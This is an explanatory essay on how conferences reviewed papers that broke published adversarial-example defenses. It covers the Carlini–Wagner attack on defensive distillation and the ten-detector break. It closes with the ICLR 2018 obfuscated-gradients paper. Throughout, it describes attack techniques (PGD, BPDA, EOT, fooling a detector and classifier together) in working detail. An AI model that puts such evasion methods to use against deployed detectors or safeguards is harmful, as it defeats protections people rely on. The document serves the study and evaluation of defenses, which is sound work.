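# How peer review has treated papers that break published adversarial defenses

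## Adversarial defenses, attacks on them, and how conferences judge papers

Adversarial machine learning is the study of machine-learning models whose inputs come from someone trying to make them fail. It centers on adversarial examples, which are inputs, usually altered only slightly, that make a model give a wrong output. Researchers have proposed many defenses, or methods meant to keep a model correct or safe against such inputs, and other researchers have broken a large share of them. Breaking a defense means showing that it fails under the conditions in which its designers claimed it would work. In *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (2024), Nicholas Carlini, who has broken more defenses than most researchers, reports having broken over 30 published ones. Researchers now also attack and defend language models, where a jailbreak is an input that makes a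 model produce output its developers trained it to refuse.

Papers that break published defenses are awkward to review because many of them use known techniques, and their main finding is that someone else's method does not work. Whether such a paper gets published depends a good deal on what its reviewers count as a contribution.

### How an attack on an image classifier works

The standard illustration of an adversarial example is a photograph of a panda in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labeled the photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence, then "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence after the researchers added a faint pattern of noise (a caption in *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists, gives both numbers). The two pictures look identical to a person. The noise changed no pixel by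 more than 0.007, roughly the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record.

That limit is a max-norm bound, meaning that every pixel may change, but none by more than a fixed amount ε. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the usual bound is 0.3. An attacker may then brighten a black pixel to 0.3 or darken a white one to 0.7, and a handwritten 7 still looks like a 7. The bound only roughly captures whether a person would see the same thing in both images, but anyone can check whether an attack has respected it.

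Goodfellow and colleagues proposed an explanation for why such small changes matter. It starts from a linear model, which scores an image by multiplying each pixel by a weight and adding up the results. An attacker can shift each of the *n* pixels by ε in whichever direction raises the score. If the weights have average size *m*, the score rises by ε·*m*·*n*. Because the bound ε is fixed while *n* grows with the size of the image, many thousands of invisible changes can add up to a large change in the score. The researchers argued that deep networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

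An attack is therefore an optimization problem. Training a classifier means adjusting its parameters θ to lower a loss *L*, a number that is large when the model's output for an image *x* is far from the correct label *y*. The attacker leaves the parameters alone and looks for a change δ to the image that raises the loss as far as the bound allows:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

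Nobody can solve this exactly for a deep network in reasonable time, so attackers search for an approximate solution, usually with projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues studied this method in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). PGD has three steps.

1. Start from a random point inside the bound around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives, for each pixel, the direction of change that raises the loss. Move every pixel a small distance α in that direction.
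3. Wherever a pixel has now strayed more than ε from its original value, set it back to the edge of the allowed range (this is the "projection"). Return to step 2.

In symbols, with Π for the projection and *S* for the set of allowed changes:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

Goodfellow and colleagues had used a version that needs less computation because it takes a single step of size ε. PGD takes many smaller steps, and a careful attacker also restarts it from many points and keeps the best result. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, so the search did not seem to be missing much, at least on their networks. Some defenses, however, make gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples, which is known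 as gradient masking. PGD then fails for reasons unrelated to robustness.

### What a defense promises, and what refutes it

A claim that a model is "robust" means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker is trying to achieve, what the attacker may change, and what the attacker knows. In a typical threat model for MNIST, any wrong label counts as success, each pixel may change by at most 0.3, and the attacker has full access to the model and the defense. An attack with full access is called a white-box attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends assuming that the attacker has this access, because the design of a system will become known and its safety must not depend on secrecy. Security engineers have followed this principle since the nineteenth century. The defender may still keep a small secret, such as a cryptographic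 key or freshly drawn random numbers, if it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system.

An attacker must also stay within the threat model. If the designers claimed robustness to changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, an attack that needs 0.4 may be worth publishing, but it does not break the defense.

The usual measure of a defense's success is robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack. Work on jailbreaks tends to report the attack success rate instead, the share of attempts in which the attack reaches its goal. In a talk, *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini presented the difference from ordinary testing as a one-line code change that runs the evaluation on the output of an attack instead of the plain test images. Sampling can estimate ordinary accuracy, but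 robust accuracy depends on the worst input within the attack's bound, which sampling is poor at finding. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, while an adversary may find it directly.

A published robust accuracy is an upper bound, because a better attack on the same network can only lower it. Mądry and colleagues reported more than 89% on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, against the strongest attacks they tried. They released their code and invited other researchers to try better attacks.

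*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defense is completely specified, using knowledge of the defense and limited only by the threat model. Running existing attacks with their default settings does not meet that standard. Their inventors tuned them against earlier models, and there is a good chance that they will work badly or fail outright on a new one. The designers of a defense are supposed to attack it themselves as hard as an outsider would. They often fall short, which is understandable after they have spent months making it work.

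A robustness claim is harder to establish than to refute. Ideally, a defense's designers would claim that no attack within the bound succeeds, and a critic would need only one successful attack to refute them. In practice, the claims are percentages, so a critic has to lower accuracy across a test set. If the designers report 60% robust accuracy and another team's attack within the same bound reduces it to 5%, the claim is false, whether the attack is new or a ten-year-old algorithm with one setting changed. Some defenses avoid this problem with mathematical proofs, but the proofs generally cover only specific images, and Carlini and colleagues noted in 2019 that the best unproven defenses had far higher estimated robustness.

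Readers may also conclude too much from a break. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) states that its attacks test whether each defense's original evaluation was adequate. A successful attack removes the evidence that the underlying technique helps, but the technique might still help in some other form.

### How a conference decides

Computer scientists publish much of their most important work at conferences, which review full papers much as journals do. The three leading machine learning conferences are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. In computer security, Carlini lists IEEE S&P, USENIX Security, CCS and NDSS as the top venues.

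The procedure at NeurIPS (2026) is fairly typical of machine-learning conferences. Authors submit a paper without their names. Several anonymous reviewers write reviews and give scores. The authors then respond, and the reviewers discuss the paper with an area chair, a researcher who oversees a batch of submissions. The area chair writes a meta-review, a summary that explains the recommendation, and settles the decision with more senior chairs. Separately, a conference may give awards to a few accepted papers.

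The space authors have had to respond to reviews has varied widely. In 2020, NeurIPS allowed a one-page response to all the reviewers together, with no revised paper. By 2026, the limit was 10,000 characters for each review. An author answering the objection "this attack is not new" could therefore write only a few sentences in 2020 but several pages by 2026.

Reviewers judge papers on several criteria, and three matter most for papers that break defenses: correctness (whether the claims are true and the experiments sound), significance (whether the result matters to the field), and technical novelty (whether the paper contains a new method). A break that relies on known tools can score very well on correctness, since anyone can run the code, and well on significance if many people trusted the defense, but it may score very low on technical novelty.

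NeurIPS's 2020 *Reviewer Guidelines* did not say how to weigh these against each other, and their examples could support either accepting or rejecting an attack paper. They listed showing that a previously popular approach has serious limitations as a contribution that merits publication, which fairly describes a break. But one sample review leaned toward rejecting a paper on protein docking because it was "a fairly straightforward application of an existing technique" to a new domain, and a reviewer could make the same objection to many attack papers. The lowest score on the ten-point scale was for work that is "Trivial or wrong or already known", so it covered both false and unoriginal results.

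The wording has since become more favorable to attack papers. Under the NeurIPS 2026 guidelines, originality does not necessarily require an entirely new method, and new insight from evaluating existing methods is equally valuable. However, reviewers do not always follow guidelines, and few have the expertise to judge an attack on its details.

Security conferences have a different audience. Carlini's talk included a half-joking comparison, credited to the computer scientist David Evans, of what each field calls broken. Cryptographers design systems that an attacker defeats with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, and consider one broken if the probability turns out to be 2⁻¹²⁷. In systems security, the figures are 2⁻³² and 2⁻²⁰. In machine learning, a defense that fails half the time counts as working, and one that fails every time counts as broken. Security researchers expect most defenses to be broken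 eventually, and Carlini describes breaking a flawed design as the normal remedy in their field, whereas critics in other fields can only complain.

Machine-learning researchers may care about adversarial examples for reasons besides security. Carlini and colleagues name two: measuring a model's worst-case behavior, and measuring how far its decisions are from a person's. A reader with those interests will probably ask what breaking a defense teaches about learning in general. For a security reader, it can be enough that people who might have relied on the system now know it can be broken. This difference is a tendency at most, since many of the same people write and review for both kinds of conference.

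### Which reviews anyone can read

Evidence of how reviewers treated a paper is available only where the conference has published it, and practice varies by venue and year. ICLR, the most open, posts reviews, author responses and decisions for both accepted and rejected papers on OpenReview, a public website. After a leak of reviewers' identities, ICLR (2026) froze discussion and reset scores to their values before authors responded, so the posted 2026 scores do not show whether a response changed a reviewer's mind. The organizers found that acceptances followed reviewers' opinions about as closely as in earlier years.

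NeurIPS made its 2020 reviews and meta-reviews public, without the reviewers' names, and posted them beside the accepted papers in its online proceedings. Under its 2026 rules, the reviews of a rejected paper stay private unless its authors choose to release them. ICML began publishing reviews of accepted papers in 2025, and it also lets authors opt in to releasing the reviews of rejected ones. ICML's 2018 reviews are therefore not public, and the reviewers' reasoning can only be inferred from each paper's outcome, including any award.

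Outside ICLR, the public record consists mostly of accepted papers, although most submissions are rejected. NeurIPS received 9,467 full submissions in 2020 and accepted 1,903, about one in five, according to Synced's *Google, Stanford, & MIT Top NeurIPS 2020 Accepted Papers List* (2020). Suppose that reviewers had rejected eight of ten attack papers for lack of novelty. The public would see only the two accepted papers, with reviews praising their significance, and might conclude that reviewers reward breaks. Any complaints about novelty in those reviews would look harmless because the papers were accepted anyway. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and assume that reviewers rejected a break that exists only as a preprint. It may have been rejected three times or never submitted, and there is usually no way to tell unless its authors say.

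## The attack on defensive distillation, rejected and then widely cited (2016–2017)

In 2016, IEEE S&P published a defense called defensive distillation, whose designers reported cutting an attack's success rate from over 95% to under 0.5%. Another security conference then rejected a paper that broke the defense, partly for "limited novelty". IEEE S&P published the attack paper in 2017.

### What defensive distillation did

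In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) adapted distillation, a technique for compressing neural networks. Ordinarily, a large network labels the training images and a smaller one learns from those labels. Papernot and colleagues made both networks the same size because they wanted robustness rather than compression.

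Their method changes the last step of a classifier. For each class *i*, the network computes a score *z<sub>i</sub>*, called a logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$F_i(x) = \frac{e^{z_i(x)/T}}{\sum_{l} e^{z_l(x)/T}}$$

*T* is the temperature, which is normally 1. Raising it flattens the probabilities until all classes look about equally likely. Defensive distillation has four steps.

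1. Train a first network on the usual labels at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Run it on the training images and record its probabilities. A badly written 7 might get 60% for "7" and 40% for "1".
3. Train a second network of the same design on these "soft" labels, at the same high temperature.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network to classify new images.

An ordinary label marks a badly written digit as a 7 and nothing else, which pushes a network toward overconfidence. Papernot and colleagues expected soft labels to produce a smoother network, whose output changes less when the input changes slightly. Their measurements seemed to support this, since the gradients an attacker would use shrank by a factor of up to 10³⁰.

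The researchers tested defensive distillation with JSMA, an attack of their own that changes a few pixels by a large amount. They took 100 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and tried to make the network classify each image as each of the nine wrong classes, changing at most 112 input values (an MNIST image has 784). With distillation at a temperature of 100, the attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on unaltered images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. The researchers acknowledged that other attacks might still work and left them to future work. But they argued that the defense would not start an arms race, because it was "not clear" how an attacker who knew about it could adapt.

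### Why the earlier attacks failed

An attacker could adapt quite easily because of the change of temperature in step 4. During training, softmax divides the logits by 100, so the network learns to produce logits about 100 times larger. At test time, softmax no longer divides them. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, of the University of California, Berkeley, found that the absolute values of the logits on MNIST summed to an average of 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one.

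Suppose an ordinary network's top class scores 5 points higher than the next. Softmax gives the second class a probability of about 0.7%. If the gap is 500, the probability is about 10⁻²¹⁷, which a computer using 32-bit numbers stores as zero. The gradient also rounds to zero, so an attack that relies on it has no direction to follow.

Defensive distillation is a clear case of gradient masking. Dividing all the logits by the same number does not change which one is largest, so a distilled network assigns the same labels, and therefore has the same adversarial examples, at temperature 100 as at temperature 1. An attacker can restore the gradients just by dividing the logits by 100 before applying softmax.

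In a short note from July 2016, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner made this change to JSMA along with two smaller ones. Against a distilled network, the modified attack succeeded on 96.4% of MNIST images and changed about 36 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded 86% of the time with 45 pixels, though the comparison is not quite fair because they had adjusted the attack to suit distilled networks.

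Days later, Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, reported that distillation also stopped the fast gradient sign method, the single-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, cutting its success rate on MNIST from 88.03% to below 1.5%. They did not discuss the modified JSMA. The result was probably sound, since Carlini and Wagner later found that the fast gradient sign method kept failing even after they divided the logits by the temperature, though they could not explain why. But readers could learn little about the defense from it, because a stronger attack already worked. The July note had advised designers to find out why an attack fails before crediting their defense.

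### The Carlini–Wagner attack

The two researchers then built a stronger attack, which they presented in August. Where PGD raises the loss within a fixed bound, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, searched for the smallest change δ that makes the network output a chosen wrong class *t*:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_p + c\cdot f(x+\delta) \quad\text{such that}\quad x+\delta\in[0,1]^n$$

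The first term is the size of the change. There are three versions of the attack, which measure size by the number of changed pixels (*L*<sub>0</sub>), by ordinary Euclidean distance (*L*<sub>2</sub>), and by the largest change to any pixel (*L*<sub>∞</sub>). The second term penalizes failure:

$$f(x') = \max\big(\max_{i\neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\ -\kappa\big)$$

*Z* stands for the logits, and the difference inside the brackets is how far the target class's logit is below the highest logit of any other class. With κ set to 0, the penalty reaches zero when the two logits are equal and cannot fall further, so the search then only tries to make the change to the image smaller. A larger κ produces an image that the network misclassifies more confidently.

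The constant *c* sets the weight of the penalty relative to the size of the change. If *c* is 0, the image never changes. If it is very large, the search mostly follows the penalty, and the size of the change has little effect. Carlini and Wagner found that the smallest *c* that still produces a misclassification usually works best. They ran a binary search for this value on each image, with 20 rounds of up to 10,000 gradient descent steps each.

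Using logits gets around distillation because the gradients vanish in the softmax step, which the attack skips. It also helps against ordinary networks. Gradients of the probabilities vary by several orders of magnitude during a search, so no single value of *c* can keep the two terms in balance. The logits vary much less. When the researchers compared seven candidates for *f*, one succeeded every time when computed from logits but only 78–79% of the time when computed from probabilities.

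All three versions of the attack succeeded on 100% of attempts against distilled networks, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner counted any misclassification as the target class as a success, however large the change to the image, so the sizes of the changes are more informative than the success rate. On MNIST, the *L*<sub>0</sub> version changed 19 pixels on average, or 36 for the hardest target classes. Papernot and colleagues had allowed 112, so the attack broke the defense well within its own threat model. On CIFAR-10, distillation raised the average *L*<sub>2</sub> distance from 0.33 to 0.60, but spread over all the color values in an image, 0.60 is a typical change of only about 1% of the full range.

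Two further experiments tested why the defense had seemed effective. In the first, the researchers trained networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. JSMA did worse as the temperature rose, as Papernot and colleagues had reported, but the distance that the new *L*<sub>2</sub> attack needed had almost no relation to temperature (a correlation of −0.05). Raising the temperature had made JSMA fail more often without making the network more robust.

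The second experiment tested transfer, the tendency of adversarial examples made for one network to fool another, and did not use the distilled network's gradients. Carlini and Wagner used a high κ to create images that an ordinary network misclassified with great confidence, then gave them to a distilled network. At κ = 40, practically all of the images fooled it. Carlini and Wagner recommended this test as a standard check because it can expose even a defense that blocks gradients completely.

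The defense's designers accepted the result. Papernot and McDaniel (2017), in *Extending Defensive Distillation*, wrote that the original method "can now be evaded", blamed gradient masking, and proposed a variant.

### The Euro S&P rejection

The known details of the paper's first reviews come from one side's account, a blog post written six years later titled *Reflecting on “Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks”* (Carlini, 2022). Carlini did not keep the preliminary reviews and describes them from memory, and chose which phrases to quote from the final reviews.

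The pair had planned to submit the paper to AISec, a workshop on artificial intelligence and security, because "the attack was so simple" that it did not seem impressive. When AISec postponed its deadline, they noticed that the deadline for Euro S&P, a more respected venue, was only a few days later, and submitted there instead. In the preliminary reviews, one reviewer wrote only a sentence, saying that this was not a computer security paper and belonged at a machine learning venue, and the other did not find it interesting. After a rebuttal and another month, Euro S&P rejected the paper. A few reviewers liked it, but the criticisms in the final reviews included "no real insights", "limited novelty", no clear motivation, and no systematic way to measure robustness.

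The complaint about venue is hard to defend. In 2016, Euro S&P had itself published JSMA, an attack on neural networks, and IEEE S&P had published defensive distillation, a defense against it. A better attack on that defense seems to belong at a security venue as much as those two papers did.

The reviewers' objection about novelty was stronger. Szegedy and colleagues, who first described adversarial examples in deep networks, had already minimized a weighted sum of distance and loss in 2013 and searched for the best weight. Carlini and Wagner found that this older attack no longer fails on distilled networks once it uses their function *f*. Carlini does not really dispute the objection, and the paper left the attack unnamed because Carlini doubted that an application of gradient descent deserved a name.

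The reviewers may also have seen a paper with fewer experiments. The August 2016 version tested distillation only on MNIST and did not include the temperature and transfer experiments. If the Euro S&P submission resembled that version, it lacked some of the strongest evidence about why distillation had appeared to work. The complaint about measurement also has some merit, since an attack gives only an upper bound on robustness and a reader who took the title literally could have wanted more.

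The attack's simplicity probably counted against the paper, though the quoted phrases do not show how much it mattered compared with the doubts about venue and motivation. It was a poor reason to reject this work, because Carlini and Wagner were offering a way to test other people's defenses, and a simple attack is easier to adapt to an unfamiliar defense. According to Carlini, most attacks at the time relied on clever custom heuristics that worked on undefended networks but were very hard to adapt to defended ones. Carlini's main regret about the attack is that it was too complicated. Each refinement added perhaps 5%, and PGD, which dropped most of them, became the usual choice. A more novel attack could easily have been less useful. Reviewers raised the same objection about simplicity in 2020, against a NeurIPS paper that broke thirteen defenses.

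IEEE S&P published the expanded paper in 2017, one of 60 it accepted that year, according to Georgia Tech (2017). By August 2022, Carlini described it as the sixth most cited paper ever to appear at a computer security conference. Awan ranks it first among all security papers, citing an online ranking, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, a set of undated course slides from the South Korean university KAIST. Carlini calls citations a terrible measure of impact, and notes that the paper has more of them than the papers that introduced differential and linear cryptanalysis, which are far more important. Other researchers' use of the attack for its intended purpose is better evidence against the Euro S&P decision. Papernot and McDaniel, for example, ran it as one of three attacks when they evaluated their new variant of distillation.

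### Ten detectors broken at a workshop

By 2017, many researchers had given up on classifying adversarial examples correctly and were trying to detect and reject them instead. That year, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner attacked all ten schemes from the first seven papers to propose such detectors. Three schemes trained a neural network to spot adversarial inputs. Three used principal component analysis, which finds the main directions of variation in data, and two used other statistical tests. The last two blurred or randomized the input.

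They tested the schemes against three kinds of attacker. The first does not know that a detector exists and runs the 2016 attack on the unprotected classifier. The second is a white-box attacker, who has full access to both the classifier and the detector. The third knows how the defender trained the detector but cannot inspect it, so he or she trains a substitute on separate data and hopes that the adversarial examples transfer to the real detector.

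Six of the ten schemes did much worse than their designers had believed, even against the first attacker, who was not trying to avoid detection. All ten failed against the second attacker. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

One of these cases shows how much the attacker's knowledge matters. Gong and colleagues had trained a separate detector *D* to tell natural images from adversarial ones. On MNIST, it caught 98% of the examples from the unaware attacker. To fool the classifier and the detector together, Carlini and Wagner combined them into one function with an extra class, number *N* + 1, meaning "adversarial":

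$$G(x)_i = \begin{cases} Z_F(x)_i & \text{if } i \le N \\ (Z_D(x)+1)\cdot \max_j Z_F(x)_j & \text{if } i = N+1 \end{cases}$$

*Z<sub>F</sub>* is the classifier's logits, and *Z<sub>D</sub>* is the detector's score, which is positive when the detector classifies an image as adversarial. A positive score ranks the extra class first, while a negative score ranks it below the leading ordinary class, so *G* returns the classifier's usual answer. Any image that *G* assigns to the wrong ordinary class has therefore fooled both the classifier and the detector. The researchers ran their 2016 attack on *G* as if it were a single classifier, and the attack succeeded every time. The images needed only about 10% more distortion than those used against the unprotected network.

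Carlini and Wagner reused the earlier attack algorithm but wrote a suitable loss function for each defense. The obvious choice often made a detector look much stronger than it was, because the loss varied so widely that no value of *c* worked, so they built *G* to be mostly linear. They also warned against testing only on MNIST, where a few of the defenses forced somewhat larger changes to the images, while on CIFAR-10 the adversarial images remained indistinguishable from the originals.

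The paper appeared at the AISec workshop in November 2017. Carlini had also first chosen AISec for the attack on distillation in 2016, before any reviewer had seen that attack, so the choice of a workshop does not mean that a larger conference had rejected the 2017 paper.

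## Nine defenses from ICLR 2018 and an ICML best paper award

In late January 2018, ICLR announced the papers it had accepted for that spring's conference. About a dozen proposed ways to resist or detect adversarial examples. Three days later, according to WIRED, Anish Athalye, a first-year graduate student at MIT, put up a webpage saying that seven of these papers were broken. Athalye had worked with Carlini and Wagner, and the first version of their paper, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, is dated 1 February. They had presumably started well before the decisions, since ICLR submissions are public during review. That summer, ICML gave the paper one of its two best paper awards.

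The final version covers nine defenses, all from ICLR 2018, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven of the nine appeared robust because of a kind of gradient masking that the researchers named obfuscated gradients. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly.

### Three types of obfuscated gradients

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that results from a defense's design, whether or not the designers intended it. The term excludes masking that a network can learn during training, for instance by making its gradients point the wrong way. They found three types of obfuscated gradients and matched an attack technique to each.

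**Shattered gradients** are gradients that do not exist or are wrong, usually because the defense contains a step that is not differentiable. Suppose a defense rounds every pixel to one decimal place before classifying the image, in the hope of removing small changes. Pixels of 0.43 and 0.431 both become 0.4, so a tiny change to the pixel does not change the loss. The gradient is therefore zero everywhere except at the jumps at 0.35, 0.45 and so on, where it does not exist. PGD moves each pixel in the direction of its gradient, so it leaves these pixels unchanged.

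The researchers' answer was Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Software computes a gradient in two passes. The forward pass runs the image through the network and computes the loss. The backward pass works back from the loss to the pixels, multiplying the slopes of all the steps. With BPDA, the attacker keeps the rounding in the forward pass but treats it in the backward pass as the identity function, which returns its input unchanged and so has a slope of 1. As a simple example, suppose the loss is *z*², where *z* is the rounded pixel.

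1. In the forward pass, 0.43 rounds to 0.4, and the loss is 0.16.
2. In the backward pass, the slope of *z*² at 0.4 is 0.8. The true slope of the rounding step is 0, which would give 0.8 × 0 = 0. The attacker uses 1 instead and gets 0.8 × 1 = 0.8.
3. The result is positive, so the attacker raises the pixel by a small step, say 0.008, to 0.438.

The new pixel still rounds to 0.4, so the loss has not changed. But the attacker gets the same direction again and continues to 0.446 and then to 0.454, which rounds to 0.5 and raises the loss to 0.25. The pixel has moved by 0.024, within the usual CIFAR-10 bound of 0.031, or about 8 of 256 brightness levels.

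More generally, suppose a defense passes an image through a preprocessor *g* that changes it only slightly, then through an ordinary classifier *f*. The attacker computes the classifier's gradient at the processed image and applies it to the original image $\hat{x}$:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

If *g* changes the image a lot, the attacker can replace the identity with any smooth function that approximates *g*. The substitution has to be limited to the backward pass. When the researchers used the smooth function in both passes, the attack failed completely against one defense and was many times less effective against another. BPDA also tends to need more steps, because each step is slightly inaccurate.

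**Stochastic gradients** come from defenses that randomize the network or the image. Suppose an attacker computes the gradient for one pixel ten times and gets +1 seven times and −1 three times. An attacker who trusts a single draw will move the pixel the wrong way 30% of the time, while the average, +0.4, gives the right direction. This is the idea behind Expectation over Transformation (EOT), which Athalye and three colleagues had introduced in 2017. If the defense applies a random transformation *t* to the image, the attacker raises the average loss over all possible draws. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate it from *k* sampled transformations *t*<sub>1</sub> to *t<sub>k</sub>*:

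$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{t}\big[L(\theta, t(x), y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_x L(\theta, t_i(x), y)$$

Xie and colleagues had proposed resizing each image to a random width between 299 and 330 pixels and then placing it at random inside a frame of 331, which allows 12,528 combinations. They had tested attacks on a small, fixed set of these and dismissed a larger attack as "computationally impossible". But an attacker only has to draw a few new combinations at each step. EOT, which works this way, reduced accuracy from the 32.8% that Xie and colleagues had measured to 0%, even though an attack counted as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten.

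**Vanishing or exploding gradients** arise when a defense runs a long computation before classifying. If each of 200 steps multiplies the gradient by 0.9, it shrinks to about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its original size. If each multiplies it by 1.1, it grows by a factor of about 190 million. Defense-GAN, a defense for MNIST, runs such a computation. It uses a generator *G*, a network that turns a short list of numbers *z* into a picture of a digit. Defense-GAN uses many steps of gradient descent to search for the *z* whose picture is closest to the input image, then classifies that picture instead. A digit with adversarial noise should come out clean, because the generator has only learned to draw clean digits.

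Reparameterization avoids the long search. The attacker looks for an adversarial example among the generator's own pictures, which the defense should then leave as they are:

$$\min_{z}\ \|G(z)-x\|_2^2 + c\cdot \ell(G(z))$$

The first term keeps the picture close to the original image *x*, and the second penalizes a picture that the classifier still labels correctly. The gradient now has to pass through the generator only once.

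### What happened to the nine defenses

The claims in this table come partly from the attack paper and partly from RobustML, a website that lists published defenses with their claims and any independent analyses. Bounds are the largest allowed change to a pixel unless marked *L*<sub>2</sub>.

| Defense | Dataset and bound | Claimed robust accuracy | Measured robust accuracy | Technique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
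| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 50% alone, 79% with adversarial training | 0% alone, 30% with adversarial training | BPDA |
| Input transformations | ImageNet, *L*<sub>2</sub> | Over 60% | 0% | BPDA and EOT |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (a detector) | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | None stated, but the designers' own adaptive attack never succeeded | 5% | High-confidence adversarial examples |
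| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | 51% at 0.016 | 9% at 0.015, 0% at 0.031 (corrected in 2020) | Averaged gradients |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 0.031 | 32.8% | 0% | EOT |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 46% | 9% | BPDA |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST, *L*<sub>2</sub> | About 70% to over 95%, depending on the model | 55% | BPDA |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 46% | 47% | Not broken |
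| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 0.015 | 16% | 15% | Not broken |

For PixelDefend and random resizing, the "claimed" column uses lower figures than the 70% and 86% that RobustML lists. RobustML's figures are higher apparently because the designers also tested those defenses on stronger underlying networks. The lower figures are for networks more like the ones that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner attacked.

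In *Thermometer Encoding*, Buckman, Roy and colleagues (2018) started from a theory that their coauthor Goodfellow had proposed in 2014, that adversarial examples exist because networks behave too linearly. Their defense replaces each color value with a row of ones and zeros that fills up like a thermometer, so that with ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The jumps between levels were supposed to break the linearity. They also shatter the gradients, so the team wrote a version of PGD for the encoded inputs. They then combined the encoding with adversarial training, in which a network learns from adversarial examples made against it during training. On CIFAR-10, they reported raising the best known robust accuracy from 50.00% to 79.16%.

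Athalye, Carlini and Wagner replaced each jump with a ramp in the backward pass. Accuracy fell to 0% for the encoding alone and to 30% for the encoding combined with adversarial training. Adversarial training alone kept accuracy at 47%, so adding the encoding had made the network less robust. They attributed this to the network having trained only against the designers' weaker attack.

BPDA also worked against PixelDefend, which nudges each image toward one to which a generative model assigns a higher probability. Since the nudged image stays close to the original, the attackers could treat the procedure as the identity in the backward pass. The designers had dismissed such an attack as too difficult because of vanishing gradients and the computation they require. The attackers needed both BPDA and EOT against Guo and colleagues' input transformations, which included JPEG compression and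 rebuilding an image from patches of clean ones, because some were random as well as non-differentiable. With both, the attackers made the classifier output any class they chose for every image they tried, using the smallest changes that Guo and colleagues had considered.

Breaking the detector took none of the new techniques. Ma and colleagues had found that a statistic called local intrinsic dimensionality, computed from the distances between an input and its nearest neighbors, was higher for adversarial images than for normal ones. They trained a classifier to tell the two apart and tried to evade it with an attack of their own, which failed every time. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner ignored the detector and made adversarial examples that the network misclassified with high confidence, as Carlini and Wagner had done in earlier papers. The preprint reports that the detector classified 97%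 of these as normal, compared with 98% of unaltered images. Ma and colleagues told the attackers that they had not intended the detector as a defense, so this result refutes an argument about adversarial images more than a claim of security.

Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training survived. It chooses the network's parameters θ to minimize the loss on the worst image that an attacker can find within the bound:

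$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

No step in this defense hides a gradient. PGD finds the attack, and the network learns to resist it. Mądry and colleagues had also run every test for masked gradients that the attack paper recommends. The attackers measured 47% robust accuracy, slightly more than the 46% claimed, because their attack was slightly weaker than the original. They also cautioned that other researchers had found the method hard to use on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, and that it gave limited protection against changes measured in other ways.

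Cascade adversarial training, a variant by Na and colleagues, survived, but it claimed much less robustness. Its designers had run the Carlini–Wagner attack on it themselves and reported 16% accuracy at a bound where ordinary adversarial training kept over 70%, so outsiders could not lower the figure by much.

All nine papers had passed review at ICLR, and the detector paper had been selected for an oral presentation. Reviewers could have seen the problem with thermometer encoding from the paper's own results. Adversarial examples made for a different network reduced the defended network's accuracy to 67%, while the designers' attack with full access reduced it only to 80%. Full access cannot make an attacker weaker, so the designers' attack must have been flawed.

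### From the preprint to the award

The February preprint made a stronger claim than the paper ICML published. The preprint's abstract describes the study as covering all defenses accepted to ICLR 2018, and reports that seven of the eight relied on obfuscated gradients and that the attacks broke all seven. The final abstract covers only white-box defenses without proofs. The researchers had also added cascade adversarial training, so the count becomes seven of nine, with six completely broken.

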